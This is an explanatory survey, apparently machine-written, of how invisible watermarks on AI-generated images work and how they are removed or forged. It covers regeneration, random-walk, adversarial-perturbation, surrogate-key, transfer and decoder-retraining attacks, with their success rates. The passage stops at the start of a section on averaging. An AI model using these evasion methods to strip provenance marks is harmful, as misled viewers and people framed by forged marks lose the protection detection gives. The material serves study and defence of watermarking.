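# Removal and evasion attacks on watermarks for AI-generated images

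## How invisible image watermarks work and what counts as defeating them

An invisible watermark is a signal, hidden in an image, that a matching detector can find but people cannot see. Companies that run image generators add watermarks to their output so that a social network, a newsroom or the company itself can later recognise a picture as machine-made. A removal attack, or evasion attack, changes a watermarked image so that the detector fails to find the watermark while the image stays usable. A forgery attack, or spoofing, makes the detector find a watermark in an image that the watermark's owner never marked.

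Hidden marks are older than image generators; photographers and publishers wanted them to protect copyright. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, that the newer use is a response to worries about faked news pictures and impersonation, and that laws in China and the European Union now require some form of marking. Generated images can also be detected without a watermark, by looking for the statistical traces that generators leave behind. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) considered the best such detector they knew of, which caught about half of generated images while wrongly flagging one real image in a hundred. They calculated that a platform receiving a billion images a day would have to flag 10 million real ones to catch that half.

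The obvious alternative to an invisible watermark is a visible logo, like the one OpenAI's DALL-E used to put in the bottom right corner of its pictures. Users could remove that logo with no loss of quality, as Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023) point out in *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*. Companies also attach metadata, a record of origin stored in the file alongside the image, usually in a format from the industry coalition C2PA. But a screenshot doesn't keep the metadata, and some platforms strip it on upload. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, gives this as the reason for hiding a signal in the content itself.

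### Where the mark goes and how the owner reads it

Most generators in this literature are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. Many remove the noise from a latent, a short numerical description of the image, and then turn the latent into a picture with the decoder of an autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. A watermark can go into the starting noise, the decoder or the finished picture.

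The simplest place to add a watermark is the finished image. In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) built a pair of neural networks that do this, originally to hide web links in printed photographs. The encoder takes an image and a string of 100 bits and computes a faint pattern, which it adds to the image. The decoder takes the marked image and returns 100 bits. The team trained the two networks together, applying simulated damage (tilted perspective, blur, shifted colours, noise, JPEG compression) to the marked images before decoding, so that the encoder learned to embed bits that survive it. They then printed marked images or showed them on screens, photographed the results, and measured bit accuracy, the share of bits read from an image that match the owner's secret message. It averaged 98.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

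SynthID, Google DeepMind's system and the most widely used commercial one, also marks the finished picture with an encoder and reads the mark with a matching decoder (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, *SynthID-Image*, 2025). By October 2026 it had marked more than 180 billion pieces of content, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026), and its adopters include OpenAI and NVIDIA.

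Adding the mark after an image is generated works badly when the generator's code is public, since anyone who runs the code can skip that step. Fernandez and colleagues therefore built the mark into the generator's own decoder. They trained an encoder and an extractor much like StegaStamp's, then discarded the encoder and kept the extractor fixed. Next, they briefly retrained the generator's decoder so that the extractor would read one chosen 48-bit signature from its images, with a penalty for visible differences from the original decoder's output. This took about a minute on a single graphics processor. Reading the mark requires only the extractor, and a company can trace images to individual customers by giving each one a decoder with a different signature.

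StegaStamp and Stable Signature are pixel-level watermarks, which change an image's pixels only slightly. These small changes help preserve image quality, but they also let an attacker remove the watermark, as *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves.

A semantic watermark is placed in the generator's starting noise and alters the layout or content of the picture. In the Tree-Ring scheme (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, 2023), the owner takes the Fourier transform of the noise, which rewrites it as a sum of waves, and replaces the coarsest waves with a pattern of concentric rings, each holding one constant value. The generator then runs as usual, without first making an unmarked version, and produces a picture that the same prompt might well have produced anyway.

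The owner reads the mark by running the diffusion process backwards from the picture to estimate the noise it came from. This works well enough even without the prompt. The detector measures how far the estimate is from the ring pattern and converts the distance into a p-value, the probability that an unmarked picture would come that close by chance. The pattern uses rings because rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, which leaves a ring unchanged.

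Tree-Ring's rings in the noise are still a regular pattern, and *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) reports that a neural network learns it easily. The paper's own scheme uses a pseudorandom code, a cryptographic tool introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024). The code produces strings of plus and minus ones that look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognise them even after some entries have flipped.

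Starting noise consists of numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so each number is ordinarily equally likely to be positive or negative. To embed the watermark, the scheme draws a noise vector y, keeps the size of every entry, and takes the signs from a codeword c, which gives zᵢ = cᵢ·|yᵢ|. To detect it, the owner recovers the noise by running the diffusion backwards and looks only at the signs. The key is a list of parity checks, each a small set of positions whose signs should multiply to a known value. A random string of signs passes about half of the checks, while a codeword passes many more, even when damaged.

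Gunn and colleagues prove that if the code is pseudorandom, no efficient algorithm without the key can tell marked output from unmarked output, however many images it requests. The mark therefore cannot lower quality on any measure a computer can efficiently calculate. However, the theorem describes behavior as the latent grows, and they warn that their experimental settings fall outside its conditions and should not be used where undetectability is critical. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the variant in which the embedding key is public and only the detection key is secret. For images, they found that an attacker could recover enough of the secret key to detect marks in fewer than 2⁴⁶ operations, while the usual security target is 2¹²⁸. Better parameters would increase the number of operations required, so "undetectable"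 is best read as a property of the design that actual settings may not achieve.

### The detection test, with numbers

A detector for a hidden message has to decide how many matching bits are enough. Suppose the message has 32 bits. Given an unmarked picture, the decoder still returns 32 bits, because it always returns something, and each has an even chance of matching the owner's. The probability of τ or more matches is then

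P(M ≥ τ) = 2⁻³² · Σ C(32, i), summed over i from τ to 32.

An unmarked image produces 16 matches on average and 23 or more about 1% of the time. An owner who accepts a false positive rate of 1% (the share of unmarked images that the detector wrongly flags) therefore sets the threshold at 23, as Zhao and colleagues do.

A 1% false positive rate means many false accusations on a large platform, but a stricter threshold makes the detector miss more watermarked images, which lowers the true positive rate. For example, if an edit leaves each watermark bit in a marked image correct with probability 80%, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives both the true and false positive rates.

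| Matches required, of 32 | False positive rate | True positive rate after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1% | 91% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 70% |
| 29 | 0.0001% | 9% |

A detector that requires 23 of a watermark's 32 bits to match can still detect it after an attacker corrupts nine bits, but raising the threshold to 29 lets the attacker evade detection by corrupting only four.

Real schemes also miss more watermarked images when the false positive rate is set lower, though the drop is less steep. Fernandez and colleagues cropped Stable Signature images to a tenth of their area and still detected more than 90% of them at a false positive rate of one in a million, and 84% at one in a billion. Combining cropping, brightening and compression lowered detection at one in a billion to 65%. Tracing images to customers requires more matching bits, because every extra signature adds another chance of an accidental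 match. For one false alarm in a million, a single 48-bit signature needs 41 matching bits, and a pool of 1,000 signatures needs 44.

Longer messages let a detector accept a lower bit accuracy without raising the false positive rate. Jiang and colleagues calculate that with 256 bits, a bit accuracy of about 61% is enough to hold false positives to one in 10,000, whereas a 32-bit message would need 27 matches, or 84%. But more bits are harder to hide and harder to preserve, and Gowal and colleagues treat this trade-off between message length, quality and robustness as the central design constraint.

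The binomial false-alarm rate assumes that the bits decoded from unmarked images are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is often untrue. Fernandez and colleagues found that their extractor's raw output was biased and correlated, and they had to correct it before the formula held. The binomial rate is right for any image when averaged over every secret message the owner might have drawn. But an owner draws one message and keeps it, and if the decoder tends to return bits close to that message for ordinary photographs, false alarms will exceed the calculated rate. SynthID avoids the assumption by setting its threshold on a held-out set of real marked and unmarked images.

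A true positive rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. *WAVES* (2024), a benchmark that tests many attacks against several watermarks, reports the share of watermarked images detected at a 0.1% false positive rate.

### What the attacker has to achieve

To succeed, a removal attack must stop the detector from finding the watermark while keeping the image looking right. Either condition is trivial to meet alone, since replacing the image with a grey rectangle removes the watermark and leaving the image untouched preserves its quality.

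The safe target for an attacker is a bit accuracy of about one half, the level typical of unmarked images. Flipping every bit of the message would bring accuracy to zero, far below any threshold, but Jiang and colleagues describe a detector that also flags images matching suspiciously few bits.

For quality, papers mostly rely on automatic scores that compare the attacked image with a reference:

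- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures the average squared difference between pixels on a logarithmic scale in decibels, and higher is better; 30 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 3% of the brightness range.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares how a trained neural network responds to the two images, and lower means more alike.

Neither PSNR nor learned quality scores can replace human judgment. PSNR falls when an image shifts by a few pixels, even though no viewer would notice, and learned scores reflect biases in the photographs used to build them. Gowal and colleagues used automatic scores mainly to compare candidate versions of SynthID and relied on human raters for the final judgment of invisibility. They also observe that an attacker may accept visible flaws that a company never would, so whether an image "still looks right" depends on what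 it is for. Gunn and colleagues add the condition that the attacker's own generator should be worse than the one that made the image, because someone who can produce an equally good image without a watermark has no reason to remove one.

### What the attacker can get hold of

With white-box access, the attacker has the detector itself and can calculate which pixel changes will make it misclassify an image. Attackers could plausibly get this access. Jiang and colleagues note that the decoder for Stable Diffusion's watermark is public, that an attacker could extract a decoder from a phone app or browser plug-in, and that a partner company could leak one, as a recipient of Meta's LLaMA language model did with that model.

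Black-box access means the attacker can only submit images to the detector and see its results. A public checking service gives anyone this access. Google opened one, the standalone SynthID Detector, in October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Google DeepMind invites anyone to upload a file on its *Google SynthID* page. A social network that blocks marked images reveals the same information more slowly, one upload at a time. The operator can limit the number of queries, which makes an attack slower and more expensive.

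In the no-box case, the attacker has only a watermarked image. They have no access to the company's detector and do not know which watermarking scheme it uses. Zhao and colleagues assume this position, the weakest for an attacker, in their removal attack. The attacker can still train a surrogate, a substitute for the real detector, and hope that images that fool it will also fool the real one.

An attacker may have part of the detection process without having the detector itself. Detecting a Tree-Ring watermark, for example, starts with passing the image through the generator's autoencoder, and *WAVES* notes that some commercial generators, including DALL-E 3, have used autoencoders that anyone can download.

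### Whom removal and forgery harm

Removing a watermark hurts the people who rely on the detector. A fabricated news photograph can pass a platform's filter and mislead readers, or someone can sell a generated picture as their own work. The company that made the generator can no longer trace the misuse.

Forgery harms different people than removal does. An attacker who copies a company's watermark onto a repugnant image can make it look as though the company produced it, and where watermark messages identify customers, a forged message can frame one of them. Forgery can also discredit real photographs. If someone adds a forged AI watermark to a real photograph of a crime, the photograph becomes easy to dismiss, and the photographer has to prove that it wasn't AI-generated.

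A higher detection threshold makes a watermark harder to forge but easier to remove. With a threshold of 23 matching bits out of 32, the owner catches more of the damaged images than with a threshold of 29, but a forger needs to get only 23 bits right. Publishing a detector also changes the balance between the two risks. Gowal and colleagues argue that once a model is open, removal becomes so easy that it is no longer the threat worth defending against, and forgery matters more. One defence they propose is to keep a database of numerical fingerprints of the images the company has generated, and to accept a watermark only when the image also matches an entry.

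## What has been proved about removing watermarks

An attacker can remove a mark that changes an image only slightly, even in the no-box case. Zhao and colleagues proved this for the regeneration attack, which adds random noise to the marked image and then uses a generative model to rebuild a clean one. The noise obscures the mark along with some fine detail. The model has learned what images look like, so it can fill in plausible detail, but it cannot recover the mark.

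The attacker can add the noise to the pixels or to an embedding, which is any numerical description of the image, such as an autoencoder's latent. Diffusion models suit the rebuilding step because they are trained to remove noise.

### How much noise hides a mark

The theorem uses three quantities. Δ is the distance between the original image and the marked one: square the difference at every pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. L is the factor by which the embedding stretches or shrinks that distance, and it equals 1 when the noise goes straight onto the pixels. σ is the standard deviation of the noise that the attacker adds to each number in the embedding. After the attack, any detector with a false positive rate of e misses at least this share of marked images:

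Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − e) − LΔ/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof assumes the best case for the detector, in which it has both the original image and the marked one and only has to decide which of them the attacker started from. Adding noise to each image produces a distribution of possible results, and the centres of the two distributions are at most LΔ apart. Only the position along the line between the centres helps to tell the distributions apart, so the problem reduces to deciding whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one centred on LΔ/σ. The best test flags an image when this number is above a cut-off. To flag no more than a share e of unmarked images, the cut-off must be Φ⁻¹(1 − e), and the formula gives the probability that a number from the shifted curve falls below it. Rebuilding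 the picture afterwards cannot help the detector, because no processing restores information that the noise destroyed. Zhao and colleagues took this reasoning from differential privacy, the theory of how much noise hides one person's record in a database.

Take their example of L = 1 and σ = 1.16Δ, which makes LΔ/σ about 0.86. At a false positive rate of 1% the cut-off is 2.33, and Φ(2.33 − 0.86) is about 93%. So even the best possible detector catches only 7 marked images in 100, while one that flagged images at random would catch 1. The guarantee weakens quickly with less noise:

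| Noise σ, as a multiple of LΔ | Marked images that any detector must miss, at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 1.16 | 93% |
| 2 | 97% |

A companion theorem covers image quality. Suppose that a denoiser, given a noisy copy of the unmarked original, returns an image within some distance of that original, except with probability δ. Given a noisy copy of the marked image instead, it returns an image within the same distance of the unmarked original, except with probability at most exp((LΔ/σ)²)·√δ. With L = 1, σ = 1.16Δ and a denoiser that fails on the unmarked image once in 10,000 tries, the bound is about 2%.

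The quality theorem holds however the watermark works, provided that the denoiser can restore the particular image at the noise level used. Some classical denoising methods have such a guarantee. For modern generative models, a worst-case guarantee usually cannot be obtained, so the attacker has to test whether the model restores the image.

That assumption matters a lot, because Δ measures the change to the whole image while σ is the noise on each value. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, measured an average distance of 4.19 for RivaGAN, a learned pixel-level scheme, on images 256 pixels square. If black is 0 and white is 1, then σ = 1.16Δ means noise of nearly 5 on each pixel value, which would leave a denoiser little more than the coarsest layout to work from. The 93% guarantee therefore requires destroying the original picture when the noise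 is applied directly to pixels.

A good embedding can reduce the noise the attack needs by making L small. For example, a filter that discards fine detail also discards a mark hidden there. For neural embeddings, Zhao and colleagues think any provable limit on L would be too large to be useful, since a carefully chosen change of a few pixels can move a latent a long way. They instead measured existing marks and found that the marked and original images were closer together in the latent space. Saberi and colleagues used a different autoencoder and found that the average distance doubled for RivaGAN and grew from 17 to 118 for StegaStamp.

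### The regeneration experiment

Real detectors can't compare an image with the original, so much less noise than the theorem requires may defeat them. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 500 photographs and 500 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used four pixel-level schemes: RivaGAN, StegaStamp, DwtDctSvd (a default mark for Stable Diffusion) and SSL, which uses a pretrained network to embed the message. Before any attack, each detector identified every marked photograph at a false positive rate of 1%.

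Attacks that rebuilt the images with either of two autoencoders designed for image compression, or with Stable Diffusion, removed more than 99% of the DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and SSL watermarks. An attacker could remove 98% of RivaGAN watermarks while keeping PSNR above 30 decibels. Blurring, JPEG compression, added noise and changes of brightness or contrast all gave a worse trade-off between removal and image quality.

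The autoencoders scored better than Stable Diffusion on PSNR, but their images were visibly blurrier. The removal theorem also doesn't formally cover the autoencoders, because the amount of noise they add depends on the image, and that dependence could reveal the watermark.

Only Stable Diffusion with heavy noise removed StegaStamp's watermark. Of the four schemes, StegaStamp also changes images the most. Its marked photographs had a PSNR of 28.5 decibels, against 39 to 42 for the others. A gap of 12 decibels means that the marked image is about four times as far from the original, so by the theorem the attacker needs about four times as much noise.

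### A bound on whole collections of images

Saberi and colleagues analysed the same attack, under the name diffusion purification, and bounded the sum of a detector's two error rates. Add the share of marked images it misses to the share of unmarked images it wrongly flags. After the attack, the sum is at least

1 − erf(W / (2√2·σ))

where σ is the size of the noise relative to what remains of the image, and the error function erf climbs from 0 to 1 as its argument grows. A detector that guesses at random has a sum of 1. If W equals LΔ, the formula gives the same limit as Zhao and colleagues' theorem does for a detector with the best possible threshold. At σ = 1.16W the two error rates must add up to at least 67%.

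W, the Wasserstein distance, compares the marked images with the unmarked ones as collections, while Δ compares a marked image with its own original. W is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing every marked image with an unmarked one. Suppose a watermark turns an astronaut on a horse to face right instead of left. Δ is large because nearly every pixel has changed. But if the ordinary generator draws right-facing astronauts just as often, a close match is easy to find and W may be small. W can't be zero, because then the two collections would be identical and no detector could work. Since each marked image can be paired with its own original, W is never more than the average distance between originals and marked copies. Computing W exactly takes a lot of computation, so Saberi and colleagues used that average instead.

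They then attacked 100 marked images per scheme and measured AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random marked image a higher score than a random unmarked one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The share t is the fraction of the diffusion model's noising process that the attacker runs.

| Scheme | Average distance from original | AUROC, t = 0.1 | AUROC, t = 0.2 | AUROC, t = 0.3 |
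|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.2 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.3 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| StegaStamp | 17.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Tree-Ring | 117.6 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

For most schemes, PSNR was about 30 decibels at t = 0.1 and 24 decibels at t = 0.3. At t = 0.3, the attack may alter images too much for some uses. Blurring or compressing the attacked images before detection did little to restore the watermarks.

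The attack did far better than the bound guarantees. With RivaGAN's average distance used for W and the standard 1,000-step noise schedule, the formula at t = 0.2 guarantees only that the combined error is at least about 0.2%. The true W may be smaller, which would strengthen the guarantee, but most of the evidence that regeneration removes faint marks comes from experiments.

For marks that change the image a lot, both bounds guarantee very little. Once LΔ is five times σ, Zhao and colleagues' formula guarantees only that a detector with a 1% false positive rate will miss at least 0.4% of marked images. An attacker can restore the guarantee by adding more noise, but Tree-Ring changes an image 28 times as much as RivaGAN does, and with 28 times the noise the denoiser would produce a different picture. In Zhao and colleagues' test, detectors still caught at least 99.4% of Tree-Ring images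 after regeneration. However, a weak bound doesn't prove that a mark is safe, and Saberi and colleagues removed Tree-Ring marks using a substitute detector that they trained.

### The argument that no strong watermark can exist

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without significantly reducing the image's quality. They prove that, under two assumptions, no strong watermark exists, however much the watermark is allowed to change the picture. The attacker needs neither the detector nor the secret key.

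The attack is a random walk. The attacker starts from a watermarked image generated from a prompt, makes a small random edit, and checks whether the result is at least as good an answer to the prompt. If it is, the attacker keeps the edit; otherwise they discard it. They then repeat the process from the current image. After enough accepted edits, the image is a random draw from the good answers to the prompt, and the starting image no longer influences it.

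The owner chose the secret key without regard to these edits, so the final image is independent of the key. Zhang and colleagues define the false positive rate as the highest probability, over a random choice of key, that the detector flags an image made without that key. This definition covers the final image, so the detector flags it at most at this rate. The walk can therefore evade a watermark with a low false positive rate.

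The proof assumes that the attacker has:

- **A quality oracle**, which scores any output as an answer to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking work is usually easier than producing it, so a model good enough to generate the image should be able to judge it.
- **A perturbation oracle**, which makes random edits that preserve quality with some probability well above zero. Its walk must also mix: it must be able to reach any good image from any other without passing through bad ones, and it must forget where it started.

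Under these assumptions, the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − false positive rate)/2, or 45% for a detector with a 10% false positive rate. The probability is halved because this version of the theorem assumes mixing only among outputs of at least median quality, so it covers only marked images that start at or above that quality. If the walk also mixes at lower quality levels, the success rate approaches 1 minus the false positive rate. The number of edits grows with the time the walk takes to mix and with the share of edits that the quality check rejects.

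Such a walk isn't possible for prompts that have only one good answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that those prompts can't be watermarked either, since a watermark works by choosing among many acceptable outputs.

### What happened when they tried it on images

Most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments were on text, but they also attacked two image watermarks, Stable Signature and the classical Invisible Watermark scheme that ships with Stable Diffusion. They generated 200 images and kept those with a clearly detectable mark, which left 141 for Invisible Watermark. For each edit, an older Stable Diffusion model repainted a small random square, and a model trained on human preferences scored the result. The attack continued until 100 edits had been accepted.

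The average p-value rose from 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature, and from 0.00002 to 0.206 for Invisible Watermark. Quality fell slightly, with average scores of −0.09 and −0.14 on a scale from −1 (GPT-4 strongly preferred the original) to +1 (GPT-4 strongly preferred the attacked image).

After 100 edits, the average p-values in both walks were still below the roughly 0.5 expected of images with no trace of a mark, so neither walk had reached the state that the theorem describes. Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary because the repainting model was not much weaker than the generators under attack. Both marks were also pixel-level. The theorem is distinctive because it covers semantic marks as well, but they ran no image experiment on those.

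The theorem guarantees an image of equal quality, but not necessarily the same image. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, the attack changed backgrounds and the shapes of objects. Such changes hardly matter to someone who wants any convincing picture of a flooded street, but they matter more to someone who needs to keep a particular picture, with a specific face and expression.

Zhang and colleagues also say that weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes, remain useful. A developer can use them to keep generated images out of training data, and they make misuse harder for people who won't put in much effort.

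### Replies to the argument

Nobody has refuted the proof, but several researchers dispute its assumptions. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on text. To check for mixing, they ran the walk from one of two texts written for the same prompt, then used language models to identify which text the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the models would have done no better than chance, but they were right in all 4,555 tests, even after as many as 1,000 edits. The best automatic quality judge agreed only moderately with human raters, with an F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances two kinds of error) of 77%. On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, which fell to 10% after people rejected the texts that had got worse.

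The mixing test shows that the walks never reached the state that the proof requires. But an attacker only needs to erase the trace that the detector looks for, not every trace of the original. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' results, many texts lost their watermark but remained recognisable. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one scheme's mark in 75% of cases, and in 49% after human review. The human review was small, with ten volunteers who looked at no more than 20 texts for each combination of scheme and attack.

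They raise a more basic doubt about whether the walk can reach every good output. Two good stories may be so different that every path of small edits between them passes through nonsense, which would confine the attacker to texts similar to the original. The same could be true of images, but neither team measured mixing for images. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects to the quality oracle in the case of computer code, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves as the prompt requires. This objection doesn't apply to images, whose quality depends mostly on how they look.

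### Proofs in the defender's favour

More recent theorems address what a watermark in the starting noise can survive. In *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators*, Jeon, Lee and Lim (2026) treat the generator as a noisy channel that carries a message from the latent to the finished image. The attacker maps the image back to a latent and runs the same generator again. For a simplified model in which the latent and the output are single numbers drawn from normal distributions, they calculate how much of the message can survive one such pass and how that amount shrinks with each further pass. A short enough message survives a limited number of passes. Their worst-case result covers only a single pass, and finding the worst attack over several passes remains an open problem.

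Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, start from a weakness in the undetectable watermark of Gunn and colleagues. An attacker who knows how the scheme works but doesn't have the key can easily damage its hidden codeword by flipping the signs of the numbers in the starting noise that are closest to zero. An earlier defence used a secret rotation of the noise to hide the signs. Lee and Chang show that an attacker could recover the rotation by sending the detector a large batch of queries, but for Stable Diffusion 2.1 this would take on the order of 100 million queries or more, which they consider impractical.

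One watermarking scheme adds a fresh rotation for every image. Its designers prove that no efficient attacker who changes the starting noise by a given amount does noticeably better than one who adds random noise √2 times as large. The factor of √2 arises because the attacker may learn which half of the dimensions holds one part of the codeword, and can then concentrate the whole change there.

The proof covers attackers who send all their queries at once, before they receive the image they want to clean, and it doesn't establish how much random noise the mark can withstand. It is consistent with *Watermarks in the Sand* because Lee and Chang limit how far the attacker may move the starting noise, while Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change the picture by any amount as long as its quality holds.

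## Experiments with individual removal and forgery attacks

The proofs do not show how much an attacker must change a real image to defeat a real detector. Experiments since 2023 show that this depends mostly on what the attacker has access to. Tiny changes are enough for an attacker who has the detector, but other attackers have to build a substitute detector or collect watermarked images.

### Attacks that use the detector

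An attacker who has the decoder can compute an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image that makes a neural network produce the wrong output. Jiang and colleagues used such perturbations against watermarks in a family of attacks called WEvade. They tested WEvade on two learned pixel-level schemes, HiDDeN with 30-bit messages and UDH with 256-bit messages, using 100 images from each of three collections.

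The simplest version looks for the smallest change to an image that flips every bit the decoder reads. This always defeats an ordinary detector but never the double-tail detector that Jiang and colleagues propose, which flags an image if its bit accuracy is either above a threshold τ or below 1 − τ. With 256-bit messages, adding the second cut-off while holding false positives to one in 10,000 raises τ only from 61.3% to 62.1%.

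A better version of WEvade picks a random message and alters the image so that the decoder outputs something close to it. The attacker doesn't know the owner's message, but a random message will match about half of its bits, so the image looks unmarked to both kinds of detector. For a 30-bit message and a threshold of about 83%, the paper's theorem guarantees that more than 99.9% of successfully altered images escape the double-tail detector. At a threshold of 60% the guarantee drops to 64%, but that detector would also flag about 36% of unmarked images. Ordinary edits such as blurring and JPEG compression never evaded detection when Jiang and colleagues limited them to changes as small as WEvade's.

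If the attacker can only query the detector, WEvade starts from a damaged copy, such as a heavily compressed one, in which the detector no longer finds the watermark. It then moves the copy back towards the watermarked image in small steps, querying the detector to check that the copy stays undetected. The result always evades the detector that was queried, so the attack's success is measured by image quality. With 30 queries per image, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 3.2% of the brightness range, or about 8 levels out of 255. Random noise needed changes of 11%, JPEG compression 21% and blurring 40% to evade detection almost as reliably. Jiang and colleagues note that an attacker may be willing to make many queries to produce a single convincing fake of a public figure.

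Jiang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the encoder and decoder learn from attacked images. The attack succeeded just as often, though it needed more queries or larger changes, which were still too small to alter the look of the image. The training also reduced the HiDDeN decoder's average bit accuracy to about 87%, and with a 95% threshold it missed 99.6% of unattacked watermarked images. They concluded that watermarks need a proven guarantee that no change below a certain size can corrupt the message.

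### Surrogate keys

Designers often publish a watermarking method and keep only the key secret. Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023) found in *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* that a secret key can offer little protection. Their attacker uses the published method and a weaker, openly available generator to make a surrogate key, then learns to erase watermarks made with that key. If the scheme's detector isn't suited to this optimisation, the attacker trains a neural network to imitate the detector.

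The attacker can use the surrogate key to compute a perturbation for each image, or to retrain an autoencoder so that it removes the message from an image but preserves its appearance. Lukas and colleagues marked images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and gave the attacker version 1.1. They tested five schemes with three secret keys each, at a false positive rate of 1%. Perturbations that changed pixel values by at most 2 levels out of 255 cut Tree-Ring's true positive rate to 5.2%. For the other four schemes, one pass through the retrained autoencoder worked better and left true positive rates between 0.8% and 6.3%. Preparing an attack took less than an hour on one graphics processor, and the attacker could reuse the autoencoder on any number of images.

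Without retraining, the autoencoder defeated only one of the five schemes, and RivaGAN was not the one. Zhao and colleagues had removed RivaGAN marks with ordinary compression autoencoders, so the choice of autoencoder also matters.

Lukas and colleagues consider it a design flaw that a single surrogate key is enough for an attack, because it means the key has little influence on the watermark. They recommend making keys more random. RivaGAN and WDM, a scheme that trains a new encoder for every key, both withstood perturbations of up to 10 levels out of 255, perhaps because their keys differ more. Companies can also keep the method secret, but that protection ends if the method leaks.

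### Surrogates without access to the detector or key

WEvade also included a no-box attack, which trained one surrogate decoder and attacked it in place of the real one. It mostly failed against strict detectors, because the surrogate and the real decoder extracted different messages from the same image. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks*, were much more successful with up to 100 surrogates. They searched for a single perturbation that would make every surrogate decode the opposite of its original message, expecting that the real decoder would then decode the image incorrectly too. The search stopped early so that bit accuracy wouldn't fall low enough to trigger a double-tail detector. Computing a separate perturbation for each surrogate and averaging the results did not work.

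The surrogates were trained on DALL-E 2 images, and the target detectors on Stable Diffusion or Midjourney images. With 100 surrogates, the attack evaded detection more than 85% of the time, whatever the target's architecture or message length. Against a simple target with a 30-bit message, it succeeded every time with 40 surrogates and a maximum pixel change of 9% of the brightness range. Against a larger network, it needed 60 surrogates and a change of 14%. These changes are several times larger than WEvade's with 30 queries, though SSIM, a standard similarity score that equals 1 for identical images, stayed above 0.92. Training the surrogates took 6.5 hours on one graphics processor, and each image then took about three minutes.

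By this time, Jiang's group had built versions of HiDDeN and StegaStamp with the kind of guarantee they had called for in 2023. The transfer attack still evaded both more than 77% of the time. It made larger changes than the guarantees covered, and the images still looked good.

For these tests, half the surrogates were HiDDeN models and half were StegaStamp models, so every learned scheme under attack closely resembled some of the surrogates. (Stable Signature, another target, uses a HiDDeN decoder.) The attack also worked on an older scheme with no neural network, but it needed more surrogates. Hu and colleagues say it is unclear how well the attack would work against an entirely unfamiliar design. They suggest that companies develop such designs and keep them confidential.

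Saberi and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier, rather than a surrogate watermarking model, to tell 7,500 marked images from 7,500 unmarked ones. It was more than 99.8% accurate. They then computed perturbations that fooled the classifier, and these also worked against the real detector. A change of 2 levels in 255 cut Tree-Ring's AUROC to 0.14, where 0.5 is chance. StegaStamp's AUROC was still 0.92 at 8 levels and reached chance only at 12, where the changes may be visible. *WAVES* later failed to reproduce the StegaStamp result.

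An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tended to score unmarked images higher than marked ones. Saberi and colleagues also perturbed the unmarked images to raise their scores, so the AUROC of 0.14 reflects both forgery and removal.

Blurring or compressing the images before detection did not undo the attack on Tree-Ring. Regenerating them with a diffusion model helped against small perturbations. It raised Tree-Ring's AUROC from 0.04 to 0.89 at 4 levels, but only to about chance at 8 levels. Regeneration also damaged StegaStamp's watermark, lowering the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.70 at 8 levels.

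### Removing the mark from the generator itself

Users who run an open generator on their own machines can replace marked starting noise with ordinary noise as easily as they can skip a step that marks finished images. Stable Signature has no such step to remove because its mark is in the decoder's weights, but anyone who has the weights can retrain them.

*Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a second paper by the team behind the transfer attack, describes how to retrain the decoder to leave the mark out. The team took unmarked images and estimated, for each one, the latent from which the decoder would produce a marked copy. They then trained the decoder to produce the unmarked original from that latent. If the company has released the matching encoder, the attacker can use it to get the latents. Otherwise the attacker has to search for them, which takes more computation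 but needs only the published parts of the generator.

The Stable Signature paper had tested a similar attack and found that it blurred the images, which was part of its case that the mark was robust. Hu and colleagues' attack removed the mark from Stable Diffusion 2.1's output while preserving detail. The attack only has to be done once, after which every new image is unmarked. They offer no remedy and call robust watermarking of open generators an unsolved problem.

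### Averaging marked images

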